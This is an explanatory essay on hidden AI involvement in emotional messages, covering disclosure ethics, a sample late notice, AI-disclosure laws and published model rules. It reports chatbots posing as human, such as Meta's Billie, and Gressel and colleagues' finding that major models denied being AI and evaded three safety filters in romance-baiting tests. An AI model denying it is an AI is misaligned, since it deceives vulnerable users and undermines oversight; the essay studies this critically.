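One argument for asking less of companies than of universities is that companies change their products all the time, and asking for consent to each small test would exhaust users without protecting them. Testing can also be better for users than not testing. A company may lawfully give everyone a new version without knowing whether it is worse, so it seems odd to object when it tries the version on half of them first. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer calls this objection the "A/B illusion". Customers can also leave, and consumer law gives them some protection. Universities depend on public trust and often public money, which is a reason to hold them to a higher standard.

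However, a person who confides in a hidden AI has the same interests at stake whether a company or a university runs the test. Customers can't leave over something they don't know about, and a company may reach far more people than a university study. Treating the two differently also rewards secrecy, because a company that keeps its results to itself can more easily say that it wasn't doing research.

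The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had recently tested how persuasive its models were on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without experimenting on anyone who hadn't consented. The company's design was more considerate in this case, which suggests that the type of institution is a poor guide to how well it treats people.

It makes more sense to base the duty on what the test does to people. Meyer's argument is persuasive when it would be acceptable to give everyone either version, as with two layouts for a chat window, but it fails when one version secretly replaces a human listener with an AI, because giving that version to everyone would also be wrong.

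## Should a person who was comforted be told, and how?

A sender who has secretly used an AI can no longer ask the recipient first, but can still decide whether to tell them. In one version of the card experiment, Anna is in hospital with a terminal illness. Suppose she has read Roberta's card, felt loved and put it by her bed, and Roberta now regrets letting ChatGPT write it. Confessing might make Roberta feel better, but it is hard to see what Anna would gain.

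### The case for silence

A confession can't add to the comfort Anna got from the card, and it might hurt her badly when she has little time to recover.

Emma Levine, a behavioral scientist at the University of Chicago's business school, found in *Community standards of deception* that people accept deception, and want it for themselves, when it prevents "unnecessary harm". The truth does unnecessary harm if it causes pain and the person can't learn from it or use it. According to Chicago Booth, most participants approved of lying to people who were emotionally fragile, near death or unable to change the situation. A majority also approved when they imagined being the person deceived. One participant would rather hear that a beloved dog had died peacefully in its sleep than that a negligent driver had hit it.

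Anna's case fits this description closely, and Roberta wouldn't even have to lie. She could just say nothing.

A confession can also be selfish. *The surprising costs of silence* (2018), which reports seven experiments with 3,883 people, found that people deciding whether to deceive focus more on harm to themselves, such as guilt, while the people they deceive care more about whether the deception helps or harms them. A guilty sender may therefore confess mainly for relief and hurt the recipient by doing so.

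Some recipients may not want to know. In the online therapy trial, only about 20% of participants asked who had written their feedback. But the participants already knew that an AI might have written it, so they could decline the details without being deceived.

### The case for telling

Levine's test permits silence only if the truth is useless to the recipient, but the truth is usually useful. When Hope learned that AI had helped with her therapist's message about her dog, she could decide whether to stay in therapy and what to confide there. Avery could decide whether to stay with her boyfriend. Both could also ask what had happened to the words they had written, which requires knowing that an AI received them.

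Anat Perry, Rubin's co-author, argues that people value empathy partly for what it predicts. In a talk reported in The Justice's *Psychology department colloquium* (2026), she said that unexpected kindness from a colleague or neighbor signals that "this person is someone that I can now trust". Perry (2026) adds in *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI* that AI-written or AI-edited replies lose credibility as signals because empathy is supposed to show effort. If she is right, recipients who don't know about the AI will keep relying on a signal that may be false, and they may forgive more, confide more or stay longer than they otherwise would.

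The sender is also badly placed to judge what is best for the recipient, since silence protects the sender's reputation too. Lupoli, Levine and Greenberg (2018), in *Paternalistic lies*, report seven studies with 2,260 participants. People appreciated lies that clearly benefited them but resented lies that required the liar to guess at their interests. They thought such liars lacked good intentions, violated their autonomy and misjudged their preferences. The resentment persisted even when the lie brought them the outcome they preferred. A recipient who finds out may therefore still resent the sender, even if the message was comforting.

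Levine explains in Chicago Booth's *A ‘Good’ Lie Can Increase Trust* that a kind lie can make people trust the liar's goodwill more, but always makes them trust what the liar says less. This matters a great deal in an emotional exchange by text, where the recipient has little besides the words to go on. The recipient may also find out anyway, and being found out seems to damage trust more than admitting the lie does.

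Senders may overestimate how badly the other person will take the truth. Levine and Taya Cohen asked people to be completely honest with everyone in their lives for three days, and Chicago Booth reports that it went better than one might expect. Le and Chopik (2025) cite evidence in *Harnessing the benefits of honesty* that honesty in difficult conversations strengthens relationships, especially when the speaker makes it easy to take in. These findings offer only modest reassurance, because everyday honesty is a milder test than confessing to an old deception.

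Some defenders of AI empathy also reject secrecy. *In praise of empathic AI* (Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, 2024) welcomes AI empathy because it doesn't tire and seems not to favor one group over another, but calls its use without transparency "dishonest and manipulative" and says that technology shouldn't depend on people's naivety to work. This argument is about how to deploy AI, not what anyone owes a recipient later. It applies readily to an ongoing exchange, which still depends on the recipient not knowing, but less clearly to a card that Anna has already read.

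Together, these arguments make telling the recipient the better default. A sender who stays silent needs a reason the recipient would probably accept, and avoiding their own embarrassment isn't one.

### Where the answers differ

Staying silent is easiest to defend for a single past message that used nothing the recipient had confided and leaves them with nothing to decide. Roberta's card to a dying friend may qualify. In the other version of the experiment, Anna has just given birth, and the two women may have years of friendship ahead. The case for silence is weaker there, but one card is a small part of a long friendship. Roberta could reasonably visit Anna, or write to her properly, without formally confessing. If Anna asks whether Roberta wrote the card, Roberta should say no.

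A continuing relationship is different. The boyfriend who texted with ChatGPT's help for four months should have told his girlfriend before she found the stray line. The messages had shaped her idea of how he thinks and talks. Even if he had quietly stopped using ChatGPT, she would still have been deciding whether to stay with him based on those messages.

For a person in crisis, the main question is when to tell them. In one of Levine's studies, a manager knows that an employee who asks for news on a Friday is on a list of layoffs due within a month. Just under 23% of participants thought the manager could lie, but 52% did if the employee was getting married the next day. The employee would soon find out anyway, so this result supports a short delay better than permanent silence.

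If a volunteer is reading a distressed person's messages and approving AI drafts, the service can usually wait to disclose the AI's role until the person is safe. If an AI is handling the conversation alone, waiting can be dangerous because the person may believe that someone is there who could call for help. The service should immediately bring in a human and say why. In either case, if the person asks whether they are talking to a human, they need a truthful answer at once.

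Friends can decide case by case whether to tell each other because they know each other. A service with thousands of users can't, and its staff will be tempted to find reasons for silence. *Unconditional Honesty* (2023) found that people place more trust in someone who is honest without first checking how honesty will affect others. This preference weakens when people are certain that checking won't lead to harmful lies. A service could therefore commit to telling everyone and let staff decide only when and how.

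### What hidden use costs other people

AI involvement may lead readers to doubt replies that humans wrote, which weakens the case for silence as a private matter. *PeerPen*, a study of AI-assisted peer support, calls this an "authorship spillover effect". Participants predicted it, and one worried that people would ask, "Am I talking to a person, or just a bot?" The study did not measure whether the effect occurred.

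Older experiments in *AI-Mediated Communication* (Jakesch, French and colleagues, 2019) measured something similar. Americans rated the trustworthiness of Airbnb hosts from their profiles, on a scale from 0 to 100. Humans had written all the profiles, but in the first experiment one group thought the hosts had written them and the other thought an AI had. Both groups gave an average rating of 66.64.

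In their third experiment, Jakesch and colleagues used 15 profiles that earlier readers thought sounded like AI and 15 that sounded human. They told some participants that the profiles were a mix of host-written and AI-written text. When participants believed that hosts had written all the profiles, the AI-sounding ones scored slightly higher (71.1 against 69.3). When they believed that an AI had written some, the AI-sounding profiles lost 3 to 5 points relative to the others. The loss was smallest when participants had only been told about the mix, and largest when they also had to guess who had written each profile.

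Jakesch and colleagues call this the Replicant Effect, after the artificial humans in the film *Blade Runner*. The loss of trust was small, but it affected people who had written their own profiles and only sounded like machines. Participants associated AI with lists of irrelevant information, for example, and human writing with a colloquial style. The experiments predate ChatGPT and concern lodging rather than comfort, so they are mainly useful for showing how suspicion can spread to people who didn't use AI.

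More recent evidence suggests people don't become suspicious unless prompted. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (Zhu and Molnar, 2025), 647 Americans read an email from someone called Alex, such as a close friend's thank-you message or a job application, then rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity and thoughtfulness. The table gives the combined ratings, standardized so zero is about average.

| What participants knew about the email | Impression of Alex |
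|---|---|
| Alex wrote it without AI | 0.39 |
| Nothing about AI | 0.43 |
| Either Alex or an AI might have written it | 0.13 |
| An AI wrote all of it | −0.94 |

Participants who were told nothing about AI gave Alex as much credit as those who knew he had written every word, even though 46% of the sample had used AI to write or edit a message to someone in the previous two weeks. Mentioning that he might have used AI lowered the rating by 0.30, a medium effect (d = 0.51).

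Even then, participants seem to have thought it fairly unlikely that AI wrote the email. If they averaged their opinions of a human-written and an AI-written email, weighted by how likely they thought each was, their rating implies a probability of AI of (0.39 − 0.13) / (0.39 + 0.94), or about 20%. They may instead have given Alex the benefit of the doubt, because a false accusation seemed worse than being naive.

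The data are from November 2024, and people have probably become warier since. Clients of the Indian helpline, for example, became more suspicious over time. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) studies similar unprompted suspicion in Amazon reviews.

When readers suspect that AI wrote a message, they are often wrong. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) cites six experiments in which more than 4,600 people could not reliably tell AI-written self-descriptions from human ones. It concludes that readers probably distrust the wrong text as often as the right one, but the proportion depends on how common AI writing is. If AI wrote a fifth of the messages and readers guess at random, people will have written four out of five of the messages they suspect.

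If nobody discovers that an AI helped write a message, the message doesn't add to this suspicion, so Roberta's silence doesn't harm other card-writers. Honest writers are harmed when people learn that hidden AI use is common. A service with many hidden AI messages is much more likely to be exposed and to make its users doubt one another. Telling users can also raise suspicion, so a late notice should say which messages people wrote as well as which ones an AI wrote.

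### How to tell someone late

No published experiment appears to have compared different ways of telling people, after a real emotional exchange, that an AI took part. Research on apologies, kind lies and debriefings can guide parts of a procedure for telling them, but the rest requires judgment.

An apology for hiding AI use should come from a human. Zhu and Molnar describe an experiment by Glikson and Asscher in which people found an apology written with AI less sincere and were less willing to forgive. The effect was smaller when AI had only translated the apology or corrected its grammar. Lim and colleagues found a similar effect when ChatGPT had helped to write a company's apology for a data breach. Khadpe and colleagues found that an AI label made a friend's apology weaker evidence of his warmth. People would presumably react even worse to an AI-written apology for hiding AI use.

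The sender should not rely on explaining their good intentions. In Chicago Booth's *When lying helps, and when it hurts*, Levine and her co-authors say that such explanations did little to reduce resentment, although the paper's abstract says that they can undo some of the harm. In one scenario in Chicago Booth's *Why We Should Teach People How to Lie*, adding "I only meant to help" afterwards didn't improve the liar's moral standing. A brief explanation may be worth giving if the recipient asks for one.

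Debriefing studies suggest that a plain correction usually changes what people believe, but that their feelings can outlast it. The notice can therefore be short, as long as someone is available afterwards. Gressel and colleagues revealed the truth in stages for research reasons, as did *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), which recorded what people thought before they knew more. A sender has no such reason and should give the important facts together.

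| Step | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| The person or service responsible tells the recipient before someone else does. | Evidence that exposure damages trust more than admission |
| A human writes the notice. | Evidence from apologies at work, by companies and between friends |
| The notice goes out within days, and before the recipient next relies on the exchange. | Judgment |
| It says what the AI did and what a human did. | Judgment, with some evidence that recipients think better of a sender they know wrote the message than of one they are unsure about |
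| It says where the recipient's words went. | Judgment |
| It says what the recipient can have deleted, and offers a copy. | Judgment, following research practice |
| It apologizes without pleading good intentions. | Evidence from studies of kind lies |
| It offers contact with a human. | Evidence that people want human empathy, though not from people who have just received such news |

A few days should be enough to establish the main facts, and the sender can supply missing details later. In the Zurich case, users learned of the experiment 40 days after the moderators did, and a person can confide much more in that time.

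The offers of deletion and a copy follow what some researchers do. Gressel and colleagues let participants delete their data, and *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* let its participants withdraw theirs or keep a copy. A recipient may want a copy to check what happened, or because the conversation still matters to them, so the sender shouldn't erase anything before asking. The sender also shouldn't promise that an outside company will delete its records unless the company has agreed to.

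Human contact may be worth offering even if it can't be immediate. Neuroscience News' *People Prefer Human Empathy, Even When AI Says the Same Thing* reports that some of Rubin and colleagues' participants would wait days or weeks for a human reply. But it should be optional, since Shi and colleagues found that some people prefer to talk to an AI, and those people may want to continue with one that is openly labeled.

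### A sample notice

In this example, a volunteer at a peer-support service like Koko approved an AI-drafted message without editing it, and the service did not tell the recipient. The left column, read from top to bottom, is the notice. Dana and the company Larkfield are invented.

| Sentence | Why it is there |
|---|---|
| I'm Dana, I manage the volunteers here, and I wrote this message myself. | The user learns who is taking responsibility and doesn't have to wonder whether an AI wrote the apology too. |
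| An AI wrote the reply you received here on March 3. | This puts the main fact near the top and uses the word "AI", which Koko's notice did not. It leaves out what the user had posted about, in case someone else sees the screen. |
| A volunteer read your post and approved the reply, but didn't change it. | The user learns that a person did see the post, and exactly how little that person contributed. |
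| Volunteers wrote your other two replies themselves. | Without this, the user might start to doubt every reply. Dana should include it only if the service's records support it. |
| We should have told you before you read the reply, and I'm sorry that we didn't. | Dana apologizes for what the service did. "I'm sorry if this upset you" would apologize for the user's reaction. |
| To get the reply, we sent your post, without your username, to Larkfield, the company that runs the AI. | The user can judge the loss of privacy and knows which company to ask about it. |
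| We can delete the post and the reply from our records, and send you a copy first if you want one. | The user decides what happens to the records that the service controls. |
| We have asked Larkfield to delete its copy, and I'll tell you what it says. | This promises only what Dana can deliver. |
| If you'd like to talk to a person about this, write back and I'll answer by tomorrow evening. | A definite time is more useful to someone who is upset than a general offer of support. |
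| If you are in danger or might hurt yourself, please call the crisis line at the top of this page now. | Some users will still be at risk, and they shouldn't wait for Dana. |
| You don't have to reply, and you can keep using the service either way. | The user owes the service neither forgiveness nor an answer. |

Dana lets the user decide what the reply was worth and doesn't say that the comfort was real. It may have been, but the claim would sound like an excuse coming from the service that hid the AI's involvement.

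The notice would be harder to write if the user had been talking to an AI partner. Dana would have to replace the sentence about the volunteer with "No person read your messages at the time." This could be the most painful line in the notice for someone who had believed for weeks that a friend was listening. The service should send the notice only when a person is free to answer straight away.

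## What do laws require, and when?

Dana's notice to the peer-support user would have been voluntary almost everywhere. The main laws on AI seldom cover a message that a volunteer approves, and none clearly requires notice after the exchange. Lawmakers have focused on AI partners, and on what users should know at the start of a conversation or during it. Therapists are the main exception, because some states restrict their use of AI even when they disclose it.

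### Before use

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, requires therapists to get a client's written consent before using AI to help with notes from a recorded or transcribed session. The therapist must first tell the client in writing about the planned use of AI and its purpose, and the client can later withdraw consent. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count as consent, and neither does an agreement obtained by deception. Molly Quinn's therapist, who recorded her after she had asked for time to think, would have broken this rule in Illinois.

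The rule applies only to recorded or transcribed sessions. A therapist who types her recollections of a session into an AI tool afterwards doesn't need consent under the rule, although much the same information may reach the same company.

The Act also bans some uses even if the client consents. Therapists may use AI only for administrative work, such as scheduling, and supplementary work, such as keeping records. They may not let it interact directly with clients in "therapeutic communication", which includes offering reassurance or empathy to someone in distress. Nevada passed a similar law in 2025. According to the Kansas Behavioral Sciences Regulatory Board, that law limits providers to administrative uses, requires independent review of whatever the AI produces, and sets fines of up to $15,000.

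### At first contact

The European Union's AI Act has the broadest rule on first contact. Article 50(1) requires companies that provide AI systems to design them so that people know they are interacting with an AI. *Transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* requires that people receive this information no later than the first interaction.

A provider can omit the notice if the AI's involvement is obvious. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the involvement must be obvious to an average person who is reasonably well-informed, circumspect and observant, and that the exception is narrow. Thongbue Wongbandue, who had bouts of confusion, believed Meta's chatbot Billie was a woman, but his daughter recognized at once that it was an AI. If Meta had relied on this exception in Europe, her reaction would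 have helped its case, though the chatbot's claim to be real would have hurt it.

The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment to the AI Act, didn't delay this duty. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the amendment took effect on July 27 and postponed other deadlines, but that Article 50 still applied from August 2. Only systems already on the market got extra time, until December 2, to add machine-readable marks to their output. Companies had less than two weeks to study the Commission's final guidelines, which Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me* says appeared on July 20. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

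In the United States, the rules depend on the state. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. If a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human, the operator must give a clear notice that it is AI, but the law doesn't specify when adults must receive this notice. The operator must always tell users it knows to be minors that they are talking to AI.

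California's older bot law, *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, is much narrower. In force since 2019, it prohibits using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity only when the aim is to encourage a purchase or sale or influence a vote. It could apply to fake dating profiles like Ashley Madison's, which prompted men to buy credits, but not to an AI that befriends someone and sells nothing. A bill to amend the law stalled in August 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410*.

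Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) found in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* that all twelve state laws on companion chatbots require providers to disclose the use of AI. The laws in California, New York and Hawaii were already in effect, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

Health care messages have separate rules. The California Legislature's *AB 3030* (2024) requires clinics, physicians' offices and some other providers to add a disclaimer when generative AI writes a message about a patient's clinical information. The Future of Privacy Forum (2024) notes that an audio message must carry the disclaimer at the start and the end. *State Member Board Briefs* (2025) explains that a message doesn't need the disclaimer if a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed it.

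### At intervals and on request

The New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025) requires an operator to tell users at the start of an interaction that they are not communicating with a human, though the operator need not do this more than once a day. If the interaction continues, the operator must repeat the reminder at least every three hours. California requires the three-hour reminders only for known minors.

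The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025) limits the rule to systems designed to simulate a relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking emotional questions without prompting and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. A system must do all three, so an AI partner that never asks emotional questions unprompted may not be covered, even if its users feel close to it.

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025) covers chatbots that appear to offer therapy or help with mental health conditions. These chatbots must disclose that they are AI before the user gets access and again after seven days without use. Someone who opened one every day for six months might see a single notice, while a daily user of a New York companion would see about 180. Repeated notices help people who missed the first one, as Wongbandue may have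 done when it scrolled off his screen.

The EU's AI Act sets no interval for disclosure. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) reports that the Commission's guidelines call for disclosure at every new interaction and at key steps such as authorization, which seems most relevant to AI agents that carry out tasks.

Asking directly is often the recipient's best chance of learning that an AI was involved. Utah requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI whenever a user asks. According to Tobey and colleagues, Washington will require providers, starting in 2027, to stop companion chatbots from expressly telling any user that they are human, whereas several other states forbid this only with minors.

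Governor Kathy Hochul signed a second New York law on October 28, 2026, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026). From January 1, 2027, *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026) will prohibit a chatbot from suggesting to minors that it is human, alive or able to feel human emotions. Operators must also apply the ban to adults until they have checked each user's age by an approved method. The ban no longer applies to adults who pass the check, so the law would not necessarily stop a chatbot from telling a confused 76-year-old that it was real.

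All these duties concern a person asking an AI, so none requires a volunteer or a boyfriend to answer truthfully when someone asks who wrote a message.

### After the fact

These laws penalize a missing notice but don't expressly require anyone to provide one after the exchange. The European Commission says content generated before August 2, 2026, doesn't need a label retroactively, although it encourages organizations to add one where possible.

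A court or regulator could still order a late notice in a particular case. California and Utah both allow injunctions, which a judge might use to require a company to write to its past users. The FTC did something similar in a 2021 privacy settlement, which required the period-tracking app Flo to tell users that it had shared their health information.

Article 50(2) of the AI Act may help recipients find out for themselves. It requires providers to mark AI-generated text in a machine-readable way and make it detectable as AI-generated. This duty applies to the company behind the AI, not to the person who sends the message, so it could cover an apology that someone copied from a chatbot. It doesn't apply when the AI only assists with standard editing, which is roughly the distinction Avery made. But a recipient would need a tool to find the mark, and retyping or rewriting the message might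 remove it.

### Three cases

The table shows how the main laws apply to an AI partner posing as a human, a peer-support volunteer who approves an AI-drafted message, and a therapist who sends one between sessions. The entries are for exchanges that take place where the law applies.

| Law | AI partner posing as a human | Volunteer's AI-drafted message | Therapist's AI-drafted message |
|---|---|---|---|
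| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| California SB 243 | Covered if a reasonable person would be misled | Not covered | Not covered |
| California bot law | Covered only if the aim is a sale or a vote | Not covered | Not covered |
| California AB 3030 | Covered only for clinical messages from certain health providers | Not covered | Exempt if a licensed provider reviewed it |
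| New York companion law (2025) | Covered if it has all three features | Not covered | Not covered |
| Utah HB 452 | Covered if it appears to offer mental health help | Not covered | Not covered |
| Illinois therapy law | Banned if it offers therapy | Exempt as peer support | Probably banned |

The AI Act's rule doesn't apply to the volunteer because it covers only AI that communicates directly with people, not through a human intermediary. The same limit would apply to the person who confessed to having ChatGPT write every text to a boyfriend. A service whose volunteers approve drafts without reading them might have a weaker defence. The European Commission doesn't accept superficial checks as human review in its rules on published text, and a regulator could argue that such a volunteer isn't really an intermediary either. The Commission's explanation of Article 50(1) doesn't address this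 situation.

Koko's test would have fallen outside the Illinois law for a different reason. The law exempts peer support, which it defines as encouragement and guidance from people with lived experience, without clinical intervention.

For therapists, the result can differ completely from one state to the next. In Illinois, the message that Hope's therapist sent after her dog died would probably have been illegal even with a clear label, because the Act lets therapists use AI only for administrative or supplementary work, and sympathy for a distressed client is neither. This limit is separate from the question of whether the AI interacted directly with Hope, so the therapist's possible defense that she sent the message herself looks weak. The Act's definition of a licensed professional excludes physicians, so a psychiatrist might not face the same limits.

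California law might not have required a label on the message. Condolences for a dog are not obviously clinical information, and a therapist practising alone may not count as a clinic or group practice. She would also be exempt if she had read and reviewed the text, although the instruction she left at the top suggests she didn't read it very carefully.

The laws cover AI partners better than any other case, but the duties are effective only if the operator can be found and fined. A criminal running a romance scam is unlikely to display the required notice every three hours.

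### What someone who finds out late can do

Consumer law can apply even where no AI law does. The FTC treats a claim or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that affects their choices. It sued Ashley Madison's operators over fake profiles years before any state regulated companion chatbots. PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026) reports that state attorneys general now rely on consumer protection, licensing, privacy and advertising laws to police AI products.

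Consumer protection law helps less with free support or private relationships. The FTC's powers generally don't extend to nonprofits such as Koko, and an apology between partners isn't a commercial transaction. Individuals can't sue under the FTC Act. Many state consumer laws do let them sue, but often only if they lost money. Christopher Russell had paid Ashley Madison $100, but a recipient who lost comfort and no money might have no claim.

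Under California's SB 243, a person who suffers "injury in fact" from a violation can recover actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus attorney's fees. The state's general unfair competition law also requires a loss of money or property, but SB 243 doesn't. A user distressed to discover that a companion was an AI therefore has an arguable claim, though no court appears to have decided one.

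Elsewhere, users depend largely on officials to enforce the law. The New York State Senate's *Enforcement* lets the attorney general seek up to $15,000 a day for violations of the state's 2025 companion law, but National Law Review's *New York Enacts Legislation Regulating Algorithmic Pricing and AI Companions* notes that users can't sue under it themselves. In Utah, a court can order a company to pay injured consumers the money it received through a violation. Illinois therapists who break the state's law pay up to $10,000 per violation to the licensing department, not to the client.

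Recent enforcement has mostly concerned harms other than hiding an AI's involvement. Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults, according to Levy. In the Arizona Attorney General's *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*, the alleged deception is about ChatGPT's safety. Italy fined the companion app Replika €5 million under data protection law, partly over inadequate age checks, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*.

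By the time a user learns that an AI took part, the operator may be unable to pay damages and may be selling its records of what the user confided. For example, the company behind Character.AI, whose chatbots included some that presented themselves as therapists, is in bankruptcy. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes a filing by 40 attorneys general who want protections for users' private conversations in any sale of the business.

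A therapist's client can also complain to the licensing board. The board can discipline the therapist for breaching confidentiality or failing to obtain consent, but it usually can't compensate the client. It may use professional guidance to judge what a careful therapist would have done. Not telling a client about AI may not be misconduct in itself. The Medical Board of California (2026) says that the act governing physicians doesn't specifically require them to tell patients they use AI, though other laws may apply, for example when they record a patient.

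Data protection law comes closest to a duty to explain afterwards. In the EU, people can ask an organization for a copy of their personal data and ask who received it. The Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that the organization must normally name the actual recipients. A client in Hope's position could therefore ask her therapist which AI company had received her words. In the United States, HIPAA gives patients access to their medical records, but not to psychotherapy notes that the therapist keeps separately. Text that a therapist pasted into a personal ChatGPT account might never have entered the record.

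Recipients can use these rights only if they suspect something and ask. The EU's data protection law also exempts purely personal activity, so even in Europe Avery probably couldn't have used it to make her boyfriend tell her what he had pasted into ChatGPT.

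## What should an AI assistant do?

Laws that require a chatbot to disclose that it is an AI seldom specify how it should tell someone who is crying. They also don't specify what an assistant should do when a man asks it to write an apology to his girlfriend. The developers who train the models and the operators who build services on them have to decide. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish long documents describing how they want their models to behave.

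### The published rules

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), Anthropic's document for its Claude models, generally ranks ethical behavior, including honesty, above helpfulness to operators and users. An operator's wish for a convincingly human character would therefore not normally outweigh honesty.

In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the rule that Claude must not deceive people into thinking they are talking with a person, and must "never deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know". The rule applies even when Claude is playing a different AI character, such as a company's branded assistant.

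Askell and Carlsmith mostly prefer good judgment to fixed rules, but they think firm rules make sense when mistakes are very harmful or when flexibility would invite manipulation. Both reasons support a firm rule against an AI denying that it is an AI. If exceptions were allowed, an operator who profits from a human-seeming character could always argue that a particular user is better off not knowing.

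OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes how the company reorganized its Model Spec document on October 29, 2026 around five values. Honesty and care bear most directly on disclosure, and the other three are faithfulness to what people intend, keeping harm to a minimum and respect for human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that honesty includes being truthful about what the model knows and does, while care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. When the truth is likely to hurt, an assistant has to be truthful and also attend to those circumstances.

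An earlier version of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025) was more specific about deception. By default, a model should not mislead users, developers or third parties by making false statements or by withholding facts that would "materially change the user's understanding of the truth". Only an explicit instruction could override this default, so an operator who merely gave the assistant a woman's name had not authorized it to claim to be a woman.

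An operator who explicitly told the assistant to claim this might have succeeded, although OpenAI warned that using its models to mislead people could violate its usage policies. In OpenAI's own, milder example, an operator had told a bot called Fred not to reveal which model it ran on. Fred dodged the question but still called itself "just a bot".

Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice, with no fundamental change to which instructions take precedence. The 2025 wording is therefore still a useful guide to OpenAI's approach, though not a statement of its current rules.

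Both companies' rules forbid an assistant from posing as a human on its own initiative. They differ over operators, since the Anthropic rule that Mowshowitz quotes makes no exception for an operator's instructions. Meta's internal standards had no such rule when Billie claimed to be real.

OpenAI's 2025 wording came closest to requiring an assistant to volunteer that it is an AI. Models were to be forthright about anything a reasonable user might find surprising or consequential, which surely includes that no human is writing the replies. Anthropic's rule clearly covers a false belief that Claude has encouraged, but it is less clear about one that the user formed alone. Neither passage mentions correcting an earlier false impression, but both seem to require it when the assistant created the impression, because leaving it in place would still deceive the user.

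### Do models follow the rules?

In their 2025 research on romance scams, Gressel and colleagues tested whether AI systems disclose that they are AI. They report that systems from all the major vendors readily impersonated humans and denied being AI, even when prompted to disclose it. A persona assigned to a model has therefore sometimes kept it from disclosing that it is an AI.

Gressel and colleagues also ran romance-baiting conversations through three widely used safety filters, from Meta, Google and OpenAI, which detected none of them. They think the conversations look harmless because they consist mostly of friendly and supportive messages. A service therefore can't rely on such a filter to catch an AI posing as a human, and has to make the model itself answer truthfully.

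The researchers told the vendors about the problem, and the vendors have since released newer models, so these results don't show how current models behave. But publishing a rule doesn't ensure that a model follows it. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its models did not yet fully meet the October 2026 Spec and said it was exploring new training methods. Askell and Carlsmith also warn that Claude may not always behave as the constitution describes.

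Guo and Wolfe (2026) introduced tests that measure how well models follow OpenAI's Spec. Because the Spec covers many subjects, a model could have a good overall score and still deny being an AI to people in distress. A useful test of disclosure would put the same sincere question, whether it is an AI, to a model with and without a persona, at the start of a conversation and after hundreds of messages, and from calm and upset users. Conversation length matters because the chatbots in Moore and colleagues' logs claimed sentience more often in long conversations.

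The test should also include cases where a user asks the model whether it is an AI as part of a story. Otherwise, a model could get a perfect score by saying it is an AI whenever anyone asks, even when that would ruin the story.

### A distressed user asks whether this is a person

Suppose a woman writes late at night that her husband has left and that she can't stop shaking. Then she asks, "Is this a real person?" The table compares three replies.

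| Possible reply | Assessment |
|---|---|
| "I'm here for you." | This avoids the question, and she may take it as a yes. |
| "I'm an AI and can't help with this. Please contact a mental health professional." | This is honest about being an AI, but it abandons her just after she has asked whether anyone is there. |
| "I'm an AI, not a person. I can keep talking with you about tonight. Are you safe right now?" | This answers her, offers to continue and checks whether she needs urgent help. |

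If she is in danger, the assistant should give her an emergency number or crisis line and ask whether someone she trusts could come over. If it can't call anyone itself, it should tell her so, because she may have assumed that whoever was reading would send help. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) records that the company added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to the Spec in August. The assistant shouldn't claim that nobody else will see the conversation, since the operator's staff may be able to read it.

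If she is safe, she may just want to keep talking. Askell and Carlsmith use this kind of situation to show the danger of rigid rules. They worry that a model trained to always recommend professional help, even when this isn't in the person's interest, could come to see itself as something that "cares more about covering myself than meeting the needs of the person".

If she is holding on because she believes a person is listening, the truth could make her leave, and a lie that lasts ten minutes might save her life. Nobody has tested this on people in crisis, so we can't rule it out. But in experiments under calmer conditions, people still felt heard by replies they knew an AI had written, and clients of the Indian helpline often grew frustrated or left when counselors ignored their question. A false "yes" could also be dangerous, since she might not call a friend if she thought she already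 had someone with her.

It isn't always clear whether someone who asks "Are you even real?" sincerely wants to know or is just exasperated. The assistant should answer truthfully either way, because a joke or an evasion could deceive someone who really wants to know, and an unneeded answer takes only a few seconds.

### The user hasn't asked

Some users reveal that they think the assistant is human without asking whether it is. A user might thank it for staying up so late, ask when its shift ends, or say that, as a parent, it must understand. "You're the only person I can talk to" is weaker evidence, because people also say such things when they know they're talking to an AI.

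The assistant may have contributed to the mistake even if it never said anything false. *Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026) studied 24 people who often used AI for emotional support. They kept diaries for two weeks, gave interviews and could share their chats. The researchers concluded that the AI's personalized, positive and persuasive language seemed to discourage people from remembering that it was a machine. The sample was small and mostly young, and the conclusion is the researchers' interpretation, not an experimental result. But if they are right, an assistant can't blame a user's confusion entirely on the user.

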